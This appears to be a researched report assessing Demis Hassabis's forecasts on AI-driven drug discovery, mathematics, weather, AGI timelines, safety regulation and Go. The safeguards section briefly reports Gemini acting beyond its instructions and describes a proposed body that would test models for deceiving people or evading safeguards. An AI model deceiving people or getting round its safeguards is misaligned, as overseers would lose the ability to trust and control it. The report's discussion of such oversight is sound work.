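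The AI-designed drug closest to approval seems to be zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The Japanese company Takeda tested it against an existing pill, deucravacitinib, in a phase 3 trial with 606 adults. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib, as Campbell (2026) reported in *EADV 2026*. The American regulator, the FDA, is due to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

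This is much stronger evidence than rentosertib's, since the trial was large and the drug beat a competing drug. It is less clear how much AI contributed. BioSpace describes zasocitinib as designed with AI, and Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* says that the work involved Schrödinger, a software company best known for simulating the physics of molecules. Both pills block the same protein, TYK2, and the older one has been on sale since 2022, so the designers of zasocitinib found a better molecule for a target that was already known to work. That is a real achievement, but finding a new target that works is harder. Almost two-thirds of patients still did not have clear skin after 16 weeks.

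#### Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis's own company, Isomorphic Labs, has not got this far. Alphabet founded it in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. In July 2025 it was "gearing up for its first human trials" (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*). In February 2026, Hassabis said that some cancer drugs were in very early preclinical testing, and that if the testing went well the company would "start going towards clinical trials" by the end of the year.

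On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion. It reported good preclinical results in cancer and immune disease but gave no figures. It said the money would help drive its first drugs "towards clinical trials". As far as its announcement shows, no patient has yet taken one of its drugs.

A delay of a year or two is normal in drug development and is little evidence of whether the drugs will work. Investors with access to more information than the public were evidently willing to bet on them. But the delay matters for the forecast, because the ten-year version ends in 2036. If the company's first drug enters phase 1 in 2027 and moves at an ordinary speed, it will reach the market in the 2030s.

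#### Could he still be right?

Medicine can move faster when people want it to. In 2020, Covid-19 vaccines went from a genetic sequence to emergency use in less than a year. Governments paid companies to carry out steps in parallel, and so many people were catching the virus that the trials produced answers quickly. Most diseases don't allow such fast trials. For a rare disease, finding enough patients can take years, and for a slow one such as Alzheimer's, it takes years to see whether a drug has made any difference.

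Hassabis might reply that this reasoning is based on today's methods, whereas he expects AGI by about 2031. A general AI system could perhaps explain diseases that nobody understands, or predict trial results so well that regulators would accept shorter trials. This can't be ruled out, and people who assumed that AI would improve slowly have often been wrong recently. But AGI by then would leave five to fifteen years for medicine, and only the longer period is enough for even one round of drug development at the current speed.

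The claim also has a weaker reading. Fortune's interviewer pointed out that Hassabis says "solve", not "cure". If solving a disease means understanding it and having a promising drug on the way, AI might solve a great many diseases by 2046. Hassabis did not take up the distinction, and most people who hear that all diseases will be solved probably expect to be able to get treated.

### Mathematics and weather forecasting

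Progress has been much faster in mathematics. In July 2025 it was still news that Gemini could reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Fifteen months later AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists have used since the 1970s to describe the strong nuclear force. Nobody had shown that the quantum version of the theory makes sense as mathematics in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The AI proof shows that it does for the pure form of the theory, which covers only the particles that carry the force. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The other half, which concerns the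 smallest possible mass of a particle in the theory, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, though Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that it did not properly credit the human work it was built on.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is another of the Millennium problems. It concerns a function whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and it implies that the primes stay about as close to their average spacing as they could. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics.

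It is hard to think of another year in which mathematicians learned the answers to so many old questions. If this is a golden age, Hassabis's company is only one of those bringing it about, since a competitor produced the Yang–Mills proof. The practical benefits may be slow to arrive. Physicists were already making correct predictions with Yang–Mills theory, and many mathematicians had already worked out what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true.

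AI weather forecasting has been more immediately useful to the public. Google DeepMind published its hurricane model in *Nature* in August 2026. AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That gives people an extra day to board up their houses or leave. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that up to 6 September the model had predicted the paths of the 2026 season's storms better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. The two were about equal at predicting the storms' strength.

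#### Why these fields moved first

The order in which AI has succeeded follows quite closely from how long it takes to find out whether an answer is right.

| Question | What settles it | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof correct? | A proof checker such as Lean | Hours or less |
| Where will this hurricane go? | The path it takes | A few days |
| What shape is this protein? | A laboratory experiment | Months to years |
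| Does this drug work? | Clinical trials | Most of a decade |

AI systems that learn by trial and error need many results to learn from. A proof checker can check millions of attempted proofs, much as the rules of Go determine the winner in millions of games, but a clinical trial is very expensive and takes several years to produce one result.

When an AI model's predictions are slow to check, a large stock of known answers to learn from can make up for it. Forecasters have decades of weather records, so a model can train on past storms whose paths are known. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent half a century collecting. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson similarly conclude from AlphaFold that AI can unlock progress when a problem is clearly defined and the data already exist. For many diseases, the problem is not clearly defined and the data do not yet exist.

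### Energy and the environment

There is much less evidence on fusion. In his March essay, Hassabis mentions it only in a list of fields where DeepMind has used AI, and he gives no result. He also treats limitless clean energy as dependent on general AI, so even by his own account this part of the golden age has not begun.

The hurricane model helps people cope with dangerous weather, and better forecasts of wind and sun can help power companies plan. But these tools make the existing climate and energy sources easier to live with, rather than providing the new sources of energy Hassabis talked about in Seoul.

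### Could AI produce more research without more progress?

Some researchers think that AI may be making scientists busier without making science much better. Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that scientists who use AI produce more work, but the range of topics they study narrows. One likely reason is that AI works best where data are already plentiful, so scientists who want quick results choose the same topics. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson call this a "streetlight effect", after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

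AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect. Its users submitted more structures unlike any already known, and the researchers who followed up its predictions moved towards neglected proteins. Hill and Stein compare it to a floodlight. AlphaFold covered almost every known protein at once, including the obscure ones, whereas most AI tools help only with the subjects they have data on. So Hao and colleagues can be right about science as a whole even though AlphaFold is an exception. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson could not rule out a wider streetlight effect.

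Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who are often sceptical of claims about AI, point out that scientists already publish far more papers than they used to, and it isn't obvious that they make discoveries any faster. If the bottleneck is understanding, checking, or the patience to pursue an unfashionable idea, software that helps people write more papers could make things worse by giving everyone more to read.

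This is a good reason to ignore any claim based on the number of papers. The case for AlphaFold is not based on that, since its users published only slightly more. Their papers received 25% to 30% more citations, but that is weak evidence of quality because AI is fashionable. Links to practical work are more informative. Papers that built on AlphaFold were twice as likely as others in the field to be cited in clinical articles, and papers and researchers connected to it were 22.6% to 34.2% more likely to be cited in a patent. But other recent advances in structural biology had a similar effect on patents, and the Innovation Growth Lab itself calls the overall effect on applied work "moderate and mixed". The proofs are a better answer to Kapoor and Narayanan, because mathematicians now know the answer to a specific question, whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

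In November, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) with Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between how well it does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They also expect people and institutions to set the pace of change more than the technology does.

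If they are right, we can learn little from the year's proofs about when AI will cure Alzheimer's disease. A mathematician gives the AI a precise question, but a biologist often has to work out what the question is, and may not recognize a good answer for years.

Hassabis's best counterexample is probably AI co-scientist, DeepMind's system for suggesting hypotheses. He writes that in a test at Imperial College London, it went through decades of literature on how bacteria become resistant to drugs and arrived at the same hypothesis that researchers there had spent years developing and confirming. The system appears to have done this open-ended task well. But it is one case, and the researchers could tell that the hypothesis was good only because they had already done the experiments. Somebody would still have to do experiments to test a new hypothesis.

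Generating ideas faster may even make that problem worse. If AI can produce a hundred plausible hypotheses in an afternoon and a laboratory can test only three a year, the hard part becomes choosing the right three. Better AI could make more of those choices and robots could run some of the tests, but trials on patients will be the slowest part to change, because they depend on how quickly people fall ill, agree to take part and get better.

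## How soon does Hassabis expect AGI, and what safeguards does he want?

Hassabis expects AGI around 2030, possibly a year sooner. He wants an American standards body to test the most powerful models before companies release them and, if the danger becomes serious enough, to coordinate a slowdown. Google is itself racing to build AGI, so critics can reasonably ask how much restraint it would accept.

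### His forecasts

In March 2025, Hassabis told NBC News that AGI, by which he means AI with all human cognitive abilities, would probably arrive in five to ten years (Fortune, 2025). At Davos in January 2026, he put the chance of human-level ability by the end of the decade at 50% (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026).

On 27 April the South Korean president asked Hassabis when AGI would come. Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* gives his answer as "within the next five years, possibly by 2030", while Lee Sung Jun quotes it as "specifically by 2030". Both versions seem to come from the president's office. The difference matters because only "possibly" fits a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, which leaves an equal chance that it comes later or never.

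A month later, in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but thought 2029 was possible. In July he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". On 5 August he told his staff, "I feel it is close at hand", according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

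Hassabis has changed his language about AGI more than his predicted dates. Since May he has said that humanity stands in the "foothills of the singularity", a hypothetical point after which AI improves itself so fast that nobody can predict what follows. He told Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" and that he chose them to make governments and economists prepare. "Close at hand" may be another such phrase, so his estimate of 2029 or 2030 is the better guide to what he believes.

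He told Axios he was confident because the industry seemed to have found the right technical path. He called the coming year of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, a "practice run" for AGI. He did not think AI was improving itself yet, but coding agents were making engineers faster, which he called "soft self-improvement".

### Ten times bigger, ten times faster

At Stanford in May, Hassabis repeated his comparison with the Industrial Revolution: ten times the effect, ten times faster (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). In his July essay, he qualified the comparison with "perhaps".

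Historians often date Britain's Industrial Revolution from about 1760 to 1840. A tenth of those 80 years is eight, so if AGI arrived in 2030 and the upheaval began then, it would be over by about 2038. If the Industrial Revolution lasted until 1914, a period that includes the railways and electricity, the upheaval would last about 15 years.

The size is harder to interpret because Hassabis gives no unit. If he means income per person, which rose by very roughly 50% in Britain over those 80 years, ten times the change would be a 500% rise, making people six times as rich after eight years. That requires growth of about 25% a year, compared with around 10% in China's fastest decades. He probably did not have a growth rate in mind, but ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times as much change per year.

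For safeguards, the speed of the upheaval matters more than its size. Britain first appointed factory inspectors in 1833, more than 70 years after 1760, and most of the industrial age was still ahead. On the eight-year timetable, a government that took even ten years to agree on rules for AI would finish after the upheaval was over.

### Could an AI invent a game like Go?

Hassabis counts true invention among the abilities an AGI must have. His test for it, from his March essay, is coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go.

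No AI seems to have passed the test, though programs can invent playable games. In 2007 Ludi, a program by the computer scientist Cameron Browne, invented Yavalath, in which a player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. It was good enough for a publisher to sell, but it hasn't inspired the kind of devotion that leads a child to leave home at nine to study a game.

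The test would also take a long time to judge. People know that Go is deep because generations of players have studied it and kept improving. Researchers might measure depth faster by letting a program like AlphaZero teach itself the new game and counting how many levels of skill it passes through, each reliably beating the one below. Nobody has a similar measure of elegance, and people would still have to want to play the game.

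This year's mathematical proofs perhaps come closest to passing the test, but they answer questions that people had already asked. Passing would be more like proposing the Riemann hypothesis than proving it.

The three or four fundamental innovations that Kim Jong-yoon heard about at the company breakfast are a more basic reason for caution. His account is second-hand, and Son does not name the person who told him. The innovations may also have been for stopping models from failing at easy tasks, not for reaching AGI as a whole.

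Under Hassabis's definition, though, the two are hard to separate, because an AI that fails at things most people find easy does not have all human cognitive abilities. Four innovations by 2030 would mean about one a year. That could happen, but discoveries don't come at regular intervals, and a solution is harder to predict when nobody fully understands the problem.

### What other forecasters expect

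Forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters mean different things by it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave his forecast at the same Davos session as Hassabis. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, repeated his to the Financial Times in September, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a poll of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. The researcher Ege Erdil took part in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026).

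| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI works at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | Possibly 2026–2027 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", roughly the mental tasks an ordinary person can do | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has all human cognitive abilities | Around 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
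| AI experts on the same panel | The same | 2050 (median) |

Although Hassabis and the panel both require AI to do everything on a long list, their forecasts are about 17 to 20 years apart. The real gap is probably wider, because the panel's dates apply only if AI reaches the milestone this century. Erdil gave a median of 2040, but also about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029.

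Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

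This is a good reason to doubt the panel's late dates, especially since its members answered in April and May, before AI had proved the year's most famous theorems. It also suggests moving Hassabis's date back a little, since he was a company leader. But revenue and benchmark scores over 18 months are only a rough guide to AGI. A benchmark score rises whenever AI gets better at anything in the test, but AI can't meet a definition that requires every ability until it has the slowest one to develop. Hassabis similarly said at Davos that coding and mathematics were advancing quickly but the natural sciences were harder.

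After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that we were now in the AGI era, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed, telling the Financial Times that he did not think the models met even OpenAI's own definition, which requires AI to do most economically valuable cognitive work. Hassabis's definition is stricter, so a 2030 forecast from him is a stronger claim than the same forecast from OpenAI would be.

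### What the president asked

President Lee Jae Myung told Hassabis at their meeting in Seoul that nobody could be sure whether AI would only improve human welfare or might also lead to attacks on people. The president said he often used Gemini and had heard that it sometimes did things nobody had told it to do, and he asked whether that was a bug.

Hassabis replied that a model can go in a slightly different direction if its instructions are imprecise, according to Asia Business Daily. Imprecise instructions are sometimes the reason, but this explanation puts much of the blame on the user. It was also a more comfortable answer than the one Kim Jong-yoon heard two days later about failures on easy tasks. Hassabis added that AI would need "guardrails", and that people would need safeguards they could control as it gained more autonomy.

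The two main risks Hassabis named were people using AI maliciously and AI making decisions by itself. For both, he wanted countries to agree on minimum safeguards covering everything from a system's design to its security. The president said international rules were badly lacking. Hassabis agreed but thought such rules would be hard to establish, given the competition between companies and between the United States and China. He suggested that countries such as South Korea, the United States and Singapore start on a framework together, Lee Sung Jun reported.

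Both men also worried about AI in war. That month, Google signed a deal letting the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). More than 580 Google employees later asked the company to reconsider. The accounts of the meeting do not mention the deal.

Hassabis said that AI's effects on jobs were hard to predict but that the world would need a new economic model and some redistribution of wealth. The president, who has argued for a basic income (a regular payment to everyone) for more than 20 years, asked whether its time had come. According to the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, Hassabis agreed that a basic income was needed. He also suggested that the state could provide housing, education, transport and health care, with some use of market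 principles, and that some of the gains from robots could support workers.

This is weak evidence of Hassabis's own views, because the account comes from the office of a president who favours basic income, and a guest is unlikely to argue with his host about it. In his July essay, Hassabis only asked what new economic models people would need and said that technologists should not settle the question alone.

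That day's agreement with the science ministry covered AI safety, scientific research and training, Financial News reported. The only concrete plan was for DeepMind to work with the AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body that studies the risks of AI. That work could be useful, but it falls far short of the shared international safeguards Hassabis had described to the president.

### The standards body

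Hassabis published a much more detailed plan on 14 July. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of its funding. Independent experts would hold a majority on its board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

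The plan would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "frontier", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its developer lets people download it.
2. Companies voluntarily hand over their frontier models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
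4. Once the tests have proved reliable, the government makes them compulsory. A frontier model that fails cannot go on sale in the United States.

At first the companies would help write the tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so nobody could train a model to pass them. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

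The plan came soon after a chaotic month in Washington. In June the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" and wanted the new body running before the end of 2026. As of early December, no such body appears to be operating.

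The plan's tests come just before release, which leaves a gap because a company can use a model internally for months before that, including to help build the next one. Hassabis lists self-improving systems among the dangers ahead, and that danger would arise inside the laboratory. The power to coordinate a slowdown might cover it, but he does not explain how the body would know when to use that power.

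An American test also couldn't stop a foreign company from putting a model online for anyone to download. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, models beyond any government's control could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities. He hopes the American body will lead to shared international standards, though he had told President Lee that these would be hard to agree on.

### From chief executive to chair

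Hassabis changed posts three weeks after he published the plan. He told staff he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, wrote that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time on outside engagements and that the new role would let him concentrate on "actively shaping the future of AGI", according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*.

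Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over Gemini and the rest of the daily work, but not the title of chief executive. He reports to Pichai.

Nolan reports that Google had repeatedly missed release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro and that prominent researchers had left, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and went to Anthropic. Three DeepMind engineers told her that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Some staff wondered whether Google would eventually phase Hassabis out. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said that DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research.

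The Information took a third view, that the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since Hassabis may well have wanted more time for AGI policy, and Google may have wanted someone else to be responsible for getting Gemini out on time. Nolan relied on only a few anonymous sources, and Google had good reason to make the change sound like a promotion.

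The effect on his safety proposals is probably mixed. He can spend more time talking to governments, and in September he became one of three heads of the new DeepMind Institute, which studies how AGI will affect society. But Pichai and Kavukcuoglu would now be the obvious people to decide whether Google releases a model on time or tests it for another month.

### Support for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should slow the development of the most advanced AI. He asked them to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including offices and company laptops. He also wanted governments to help laboratories agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The hardest step would be an international "speed limit" on AI that builds better versions of itself.

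Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed Dario Amodei within hours. Hassabis joined them that evening, writing that "Dario's essay points towards the right path forward" and adding that the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). His statement was consistent with his July essay, which had already allowed for a coordinated slowdown, but it was vague. Anthropic promised to let the evaluators in regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow, but neither report quotes a similar promise from Hassabis on Google's behalf.

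David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape rules in their own favour. The suspicion is reasonable, and it applies to Google too. Large companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated approval process, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out, and start-ups mostly do not. Google had also fallen behind its main rivals by August, and a slowdown might give it time to catch up.

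Hassabis can partly answer the point about start-ups, because his plan exempts every model below the frontier. A small company would face the tests only if it built a model as powerful as the leaders'. The idea that Google just wanted time to catch up doesn't explain why Amodei, whose company was ahead, made the proposal.

The main reply is that nobody can usefully slow down alone. If Google stopped for six months, its rivals would carry on, and the world would get AGI at about the same time from somebody else. Hassabis describes the laboratories as "locked in" a commercial and geopolitical race, and common rules are meant for races of that kind. Amodei accepts that democracies face a similar limit. He wrote that if they slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them.

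This is a good defence of refusing to pause alone, and it would be odd to disqualify the people who know most about the technology from warning about it. But the defence doesn't excuse a company from taking safety measures that would barely weaken its position in the race. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation to act on safety. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). If Google gave outside evaluators the same access, that would be stronger evidence of restraint than Hassabis's post in September, though he has had less power to grant it since August.

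## What has AI done to Go and its players since 2016?

Go professionals play better than they did before 2016, at least as measured by the programs they now study with. Sponsors still offer large prizes for matches between people, although nobody can beat the best programs without a handicap by playing ordinary Go. For Lee, the new way of studying took away the point of his work, and he retired.

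### Lee's retirement

Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat.

He gave a rather different reason in August 2026, when he spoke to Yeon (2026) for *I Too Lost My Job to AI*. He had wanted to inspire people by advancing the technique of Go or showing other players a broad new direction. Once professionals had to understand and follow AI, he no longer saw how he could do that, and being a Go player lost its meaning. He said he had learned Go as an art, which should have no right answers, but players were now in effect studying with an answer sheet.

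The second reason is harder to dispute than the first. Lee could have carried on, as sprinters do although cars are faster. But he thought of himself as someone who discovered things about Go, and a discovery is worth much less if a free program already contains it.

AI may not have been the only cause. Lee's results were slipping before he met AlphaGo, and in May 2016 he left the professional players' association in a dispute over deductions from prize money. He gave the 2026 interview to promote an AI conference where he was about to speak, a natural occasion to emphasize AI's role.

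In the same interview, Lee laughed and called himself, in a way, the first person to lose a job in the age of AI. This isn't literally true, since no program took his place in the Korean team league and the tournaments he left still pay players. In June 2026 the winner of the LG Cup, which Lee won in 2003, received 300 million won, according to Star News Korea (2026). Lee lost his reason for doing a job that still exists. The same may happen to other people whose work AI can do better, but unemployment figures would not measure that loss.

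Lee does not regret playing the match. Asked whether he would play AlphaGo again if he could go back to 2016, he said "of course" and called it a great honour to have been the first. He does regret knowing so little about AI and preparing so poorly, and thinks better preparation might have changed a lot. It might have won him another game, since he came close in the fifth, but it would hardly have saved his career as he understood it, because AlphaGo Zero was only a year and a half away.

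Since retiring, Lee has written books and appeared on Netflix's competition series *The Devil's Plan*. In the KBS series *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, he also delivers yogurt drinks door to door, Lee Yoon-seo reported. The title is a joke, since he has a university post, but he told Yeon he was still looking for his main occupation. He thought young people facing the same uncertainty should build their skills and keep trying new things.

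### How professionals study now

The answer sheet Lee had in mind is a program such as KataGo, which the American programmer David Wu released in 2019. It builds on the methods of AlphaGo Zero. For any position, KataGo estimates each side's chance of winning and the likely margin in points. It also lists several candidate moves, with estimates and a predicted continuation for each.

After a game, a professional typically goes through the record looking for sudden drops in either player's chance of winning. Suppose Black's chance was 58% before a move and 44% after it. KataGo will show a different move that would have kept it near 58%. The professional then tries out replies on the screen until they see what was wrong with the original move.

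That last step still takes a strong player, because KataGo gives numbers and sequences of moves but does not explain them. Even Lee eventually couldn't do it. *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo* (Jo, 2026) reports a speech in which he said that AlphaGo Master amazed him in 2017, but AlphaGo Zero did not even amaze him, because he could not understand the intent behind its moves.

Openings have changed the most. Many games begin with a stone near a corner, on the fourth line from both edges. Teachers used to warn against invading that corner early by playing where the two third lines meet, because the invader gains only a little territory while the opponent builds a strong wall facing the centre. AlphaGo Master invaded early and won, and professionals now do it routinely.

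Players also memorise long sequences at home with a program's help. One of the most notorious is the "flying dagger", named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. It has dozens of moves and many branches, and a player who forgets one branch can lose the game immediately. Before 2016, a professional who met such a position for the first time had to work it out during the game, but now the opponent may have already studied it for weeks with the program KataGo.

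#### Commentary and teaching

In 2016, commentators puzzled by Move 37 had no way to check it. Today's broadcasts usually show a program's estimate of who is winning beside the board, and Lee says commentators explain games by asking AI. An amateur watching at home can see a 9-dan's blunder, sometimes before the player notices it.

A graph of winning chances can mislead viewers because a careless slip and a failure to find an obscure refutation can look the same on it. KataGo rates AlphaGo as comfortably ahead after the correct reply to Lee's Move 78, so on a modern broadcast his most famous move might have looked like another losing move until AlphaGo answered it wrongly. Commentators are still needed to say how hard the right answer was for a person to find.

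AI has probably helped students who live far from a good teacher the most. Lee Ha-jin had to leave home at nine to study seriously, but a child with a decent computer can now play a stronger opponent than any teacher. In March, Lee Se-dol said that using AI in Go education could make the game easier to take up, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. He had just asked an AI agent, in ordinary language, to make him a Go program, which took about 20 minutes. After exchanging several moves with it, he thought it felt stronger than AlphaGo, though several moves are too few to judge by.

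Beginners will learn little from losing badly to a superhuman opponent, or from hearing that a move lowers their chance of winning by 3% when they can't see why. They still benefit from a teacher who can explain the idea behind a move.

#### Cheating

In January 2020, a candidate in South Korea's professional qualifying test hid a camera in his clothes and an earpiece under a bandage so an accomplice could send him moves from an AI program. A court sent him to prison for a year. Later in 2020, the Korea Baduk Association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year for using AI in an online game. In 2025, the Chinese Weiqi Association banned a 2-dan player for eight years for consulting AI on a phone during a national championship.

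Catching cheats from their moves alone is difficult. Honest professionals have memorised AI openings, so a close match with the program KataGo early in the game proves nothing. A close match later in the game is more suspicious, but the best players sometimes find the program's move by themselves. In 2022 one leading Chinese professional publicly accused another of cheating. China's Go association found no evidence and suspended the accuser for six months.

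### Do professionals play better?

The largest study of the question covers 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues (2023) published it in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move actually played and after the program's own choice. They scored the move like this:

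**Quality = 100 − (chance after the program's move − chance after the human's move)**

If the program's move leaves a 53% chance of winning and the human's leaves 49%, the human's move scores 96. Scoring the moves required simulating 58 billion game patterns, about 10,000 for every move.

The quality of professional moves changed little for more than six decades, then rose after AlphaGo beat Lee. A study of move quality over time can't prove that AI caused the improvement, but it is hard to think of another change in those years that could have ended such a long plateau.

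If professionals copy KataGo and a similar program grades their moves, their grades will go up. The higher grades usually still reflect better moves, because these programs beat every human player. However, some of the programs' moves are good only if the player finds a difficult continuation, so a person who copies the first move without understanding it may end up worse off than with a simple one.

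*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 749,190 moves by professionals before and after a superhuman Go program became publicly available in 2017. After the release, players made fewer and smaller mistakes, and their moves matched the program's more often. The gains were largest early in the game, when looking ahead helps a human least and memorising helps most. Professionals at every skill level improved, but younger players gained more than older ones, and less skilled players gained more than stronger ones.

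#### More original or more alike?

Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that moves nobody had played before in the recorded games became more common after 2016, and more strongly associated with good play. This seems to contradict Lee's complaint about the answer sheet, which suggests that players now have less room for their own ideas.

But a move can be new to the record of human Go without being the player's own idea. A professional might find it in KataGo and play it the next day. The study suggests that AI freed professionals from some old habits, which is valuable, though we can't tell from it how many of the new moves players thought of themselves.

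A rise in new moves doesn't rule out a loss of variety either. If a hundred professionals drop a hundred different habits and adopt the same AI opening, each has changed but the group is more uniform. Choi, Kang and colleagues found closer agreement with the program, which suggests such a loss, at least in openings. A direct test would be to train a neural network to identify players from the first 50 moves, and see whether it is less accurate for games since 2017 than for earlier ones. Without such a test, the common complaint that everyone now opens alike is plausible but unproven. Even if true, it would be little evidence about the middle of the game, where positions soon become too unusual to memorise.

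### Has AI widened the gap between players?

In a speech to business leaders on the island of Jeju in July, Lee said he had first expected AI to raise the general level of play so much that there would be no dominant champion. Instead, he said, it had become almost impossible for lower-ranked players to beat the top ones, who used and understood AI better. He predicted a similar "gap society" outside Go.

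Shin Jin-seo has led the world rankings for years. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo* quotes Mok Jin-seok, then head coach of the national team, as saying that Shin absorbs AI's moves better than other professionals. At one point in 2023, Shin's record for the year was 45 wins and 3 losses. No South Korean had ever won more than 90% of their games over a full year, according to Asia Economy's *Behind the Monumental 1,000 Wins Lies Hundreds of Defeats*.

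A player with a record like this leads the average opponent by roughly 400 × log₁₀(wins ÷ losses) points on the Elo rating scale, which both chess and Go use.

| Player | Record | Share won | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Chang-ho, 1988 | 75–10 | 88% | 350 points |
| Lee Se-dol, 2010 | 74–14 | 84% | 290 points |
| Shin Jin-seo, part of 2023 | 45–3 | 94% | 470 points |

Shin's lead is the largest, but three more defeats would have made his record 45–6 and his lead exactly the same as Lee Chang-ho's in 1988, decades before anyone could study with a superhuman program. Since Go had dominant champions before AI, Shin's dominance is weak evidence of AI's effect.

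Shin also loses to other people. Lee Ji-hyun beat him in the final of a domestic tournament in April 2025, as Asia Economy's *Dongseo Food '26th Maxim Coffee Cup Ibsinchoegangjeon'* reported. In the 2026 LG Cup, he lost in the semifinal to Wang Xinghao, who was ranked only fourth in China and later won the title. But these opponents are also very strong, so their wins don't refute Lee Se-dol's claim about lower-ranked players.

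The study by Choi, Kang and colleagues is more direct evidence on that point, and it counts against Lee's view. If less skilled professionals gained the most, the gap in quality between professionals should have narrowed. Lee could reply that the study's data end soon after the programs came out, and that the improvement was mostly in the opening.

Both could be right. When everyone has memorised good openings, a weaker player can no longer hope to get ahead early with a surprise. The game is then decided in the middle, where players must read out complicated fights on their own. The best readers may win even more often than they used to, so weaker players could be getting worse results even though AI has improved their play.

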